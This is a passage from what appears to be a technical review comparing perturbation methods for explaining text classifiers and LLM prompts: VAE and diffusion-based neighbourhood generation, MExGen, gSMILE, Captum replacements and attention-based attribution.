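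Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*. They again tested XPROB against methods that use autoencoders, but this time the classifiers being explained included BERT, which was 98% accurate on Yelp reviews and 85% accurate on Amazon reviews. XPROB's explanations were competitive and more stable, which again suggests that short reviews do not require a neural generator.

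Besides its speed, a trained VAE has several practical advantages. It can run on a hospital's or law firm's own computers, so confidential texts stay there. It also never refuses to write a hateful post, which is useful for explaining moderation systems, provided that its vocabulary includes the relevant words. Its weights stay the same, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a commercial model, making earlier explanations impossible to reproduce. An open-weight language model run locally offers much the same privacy and reproducibility, but it needs more computing power and may still refuse to write such posts.

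A VAE also lets the user set the distance from the original before generating text. SOCRAT does this with the factor α, and a user can draw as many samples as needed from the same distribution. A user can tell a language model to "change this slightly", but then has to measure the change afterwards, as LIME-LLM does with sentence embeddings. Distance in the VAE's latent space is easy to measure but not always meaningful, since sentences with opposite sentiments can lie close together.

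The VAE's main weakness for attributions is still that chance determines whether it changes one word while keeping another. It also needs suitable training texts, which may be hard to get.

For these reasons, language models seem better for scoring words in short texts, although LIME-LLM's results are too uncertain to show how much better. Keeping chosen words unchanged matters less when the explanation consists of whole examples and counterexamples, but a language model could probably still avoid the irrelevant sentences that xSPELLS often returned.

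### Text diffusion models

Diffusion language models could combine fixed words with local generation. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the type that uses masks. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model learns to predict all the masked tokens at once. To write a text, the model starts with only mask tokens. At each step, it predicts every masked token, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the others again.

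The same procedure can start from a sentence with a few gaps. The model then fills them using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and must be instructed to fit the words that follow. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines how a model fills in a missing sentence between two earlier and two later ones. The model used both sides, but the earlier sentences influenced it more.

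A diffusion generator needs no requested label, so it would avoid the bias that LIME-LLM's boundary infills can cause. But it might restore predictable words, as BERT does with "hot" in "hot air balloons". Words that it fills in during the same step can also clash. In "the ___ were very ___", it could choose "staff" and "tasteless", each of which would be plausible with a different word in the other gap. Filling fewer gaps per step reduces this risk but takes longer. Neither paper uses diffusion to generate neighbourhoods for explanations, so these benefits are untested.

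If the black box is a masked diffusion model, explaining it may not require a generator. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, because the model learned in training to treat it as a missing word. The paper describes the whole path from the mask token to the real word as resembling the model's training inputs. But training includes only the two ends of the path, because the points in between are blends of two embeddings and don't correspond to any token.

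### Explaining prompts to generative models

When the black box is a large language model, the text to perturb is a prompt, which can be thousands of words long. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, therefore scores whole sentences first, then splits up to three of the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. With its version of LIME, a document of 20 sentences takes about 200 queries at the sentence level.

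The tests of MExGen removed the top-ranked parts of a document and measured how much the output changed, where higher scores are better. For one-sentence news summaries by a small model, MExGen scored 14.7 and Partition SHAP 10.7. Leave-one-out scored 14.1 using the same sentences and phrases as MExGen, so most of the gain over Partition SHAP probably came from the choice of units. The gap was smaller for longer summaries by the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, where MExGen scored 31.7 and Partition SHAP 30.7.

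Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with BERT. They report no measurable benefit over using an empty string, but give no figures. Their test also removes text, so it probably favours deletion.

gSMILE, from Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, extends an explanation method called SMILE to generated text. It removes or replaces words in a prompt and compares the new outputs with the original one. The comparison uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the words of one text must move in an embedding space to match those of the other. Replacing "students" with "pupils" costs little, while replacing it with "volcanoes" costs a lot. gSMILE then fits a linear model that predicts this distance from the words kept in the prompt. As in LIME, variants closer to the original get more weight, but gSMILE measures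 closeness with word embeddings.

The scores show which words affect the output but not how they change it. gSMILE may also distort the scores by dropping variants whose outputs do not differ significantly from the original, because these variants are the evidence that a word has no effect. If only the word "life" matters in a prompt, every remaining variant will lack "life", and the regression will have no variants containing it for comparison.

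Dehghani and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, and report reliable attributions that match human judgement. Their measure of faithfulness is weak support for this because it correlates attribution quality with the models' published benchmark results. That tests whether models with better benchmark results get better attributions, not whether an explanation matches what a model does. With three models, even a strong correlation could easily be chance. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025), Dehghani applies the same method to image-editing instructions, such as making the weather snowy.

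Some tools let people supply realistic replacements themselves. Miglani and colleagues recommend this in Captum, a library of explanation methods. In their example, a prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL, and is a lawyer, and the model has to continue with his personal interests. The user can replace "Dave" with "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", and can treat city and state as one unit so that Seattle is never paired with Florida. The male name raised the probability of "golfing" and lowered that of "cooking". Supplying replacements by hand works well for a template with five slots but would be laborious for a long document.

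Methods for explaining prompts still often delete words or replace them with a fixed placeholder. *DeltaTrace* (October 2026) replaces the tokens under study with end-of-sequence markers and divides the resulting change in the answer's log-probability among those tokens. These markers normally come at the end of a text, so a row of them inside a prompt is unusual input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each word with a mask token, calls this standard for text and claims that it avoids off-distribution artefacts. The claim is doubtful for models that never trained with such a token.

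*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that deletion can shift the input away from normal text, and describes ReAGent, which replaces words in a prompt with plausible alternatives. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), ReAGent gets these alternatives from RoBERTa, or from a related model for longer gaps. Studies of prompts have therefore used natural replacements, but generated them with masked language models rather than VAEs.

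Simple removal persists partly because it takes less computation than having another model write each variant. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes even removal as common but computationally demanding. Its method, AT2, removes tokens only to learn which of a model's attention weights predict the effects. It then uses those weights to explain new outputs and performs about as well as methods that use many removals. But if removing tokens gives a distorted picture of their influence, AT2 learns to reproduce the distortion.
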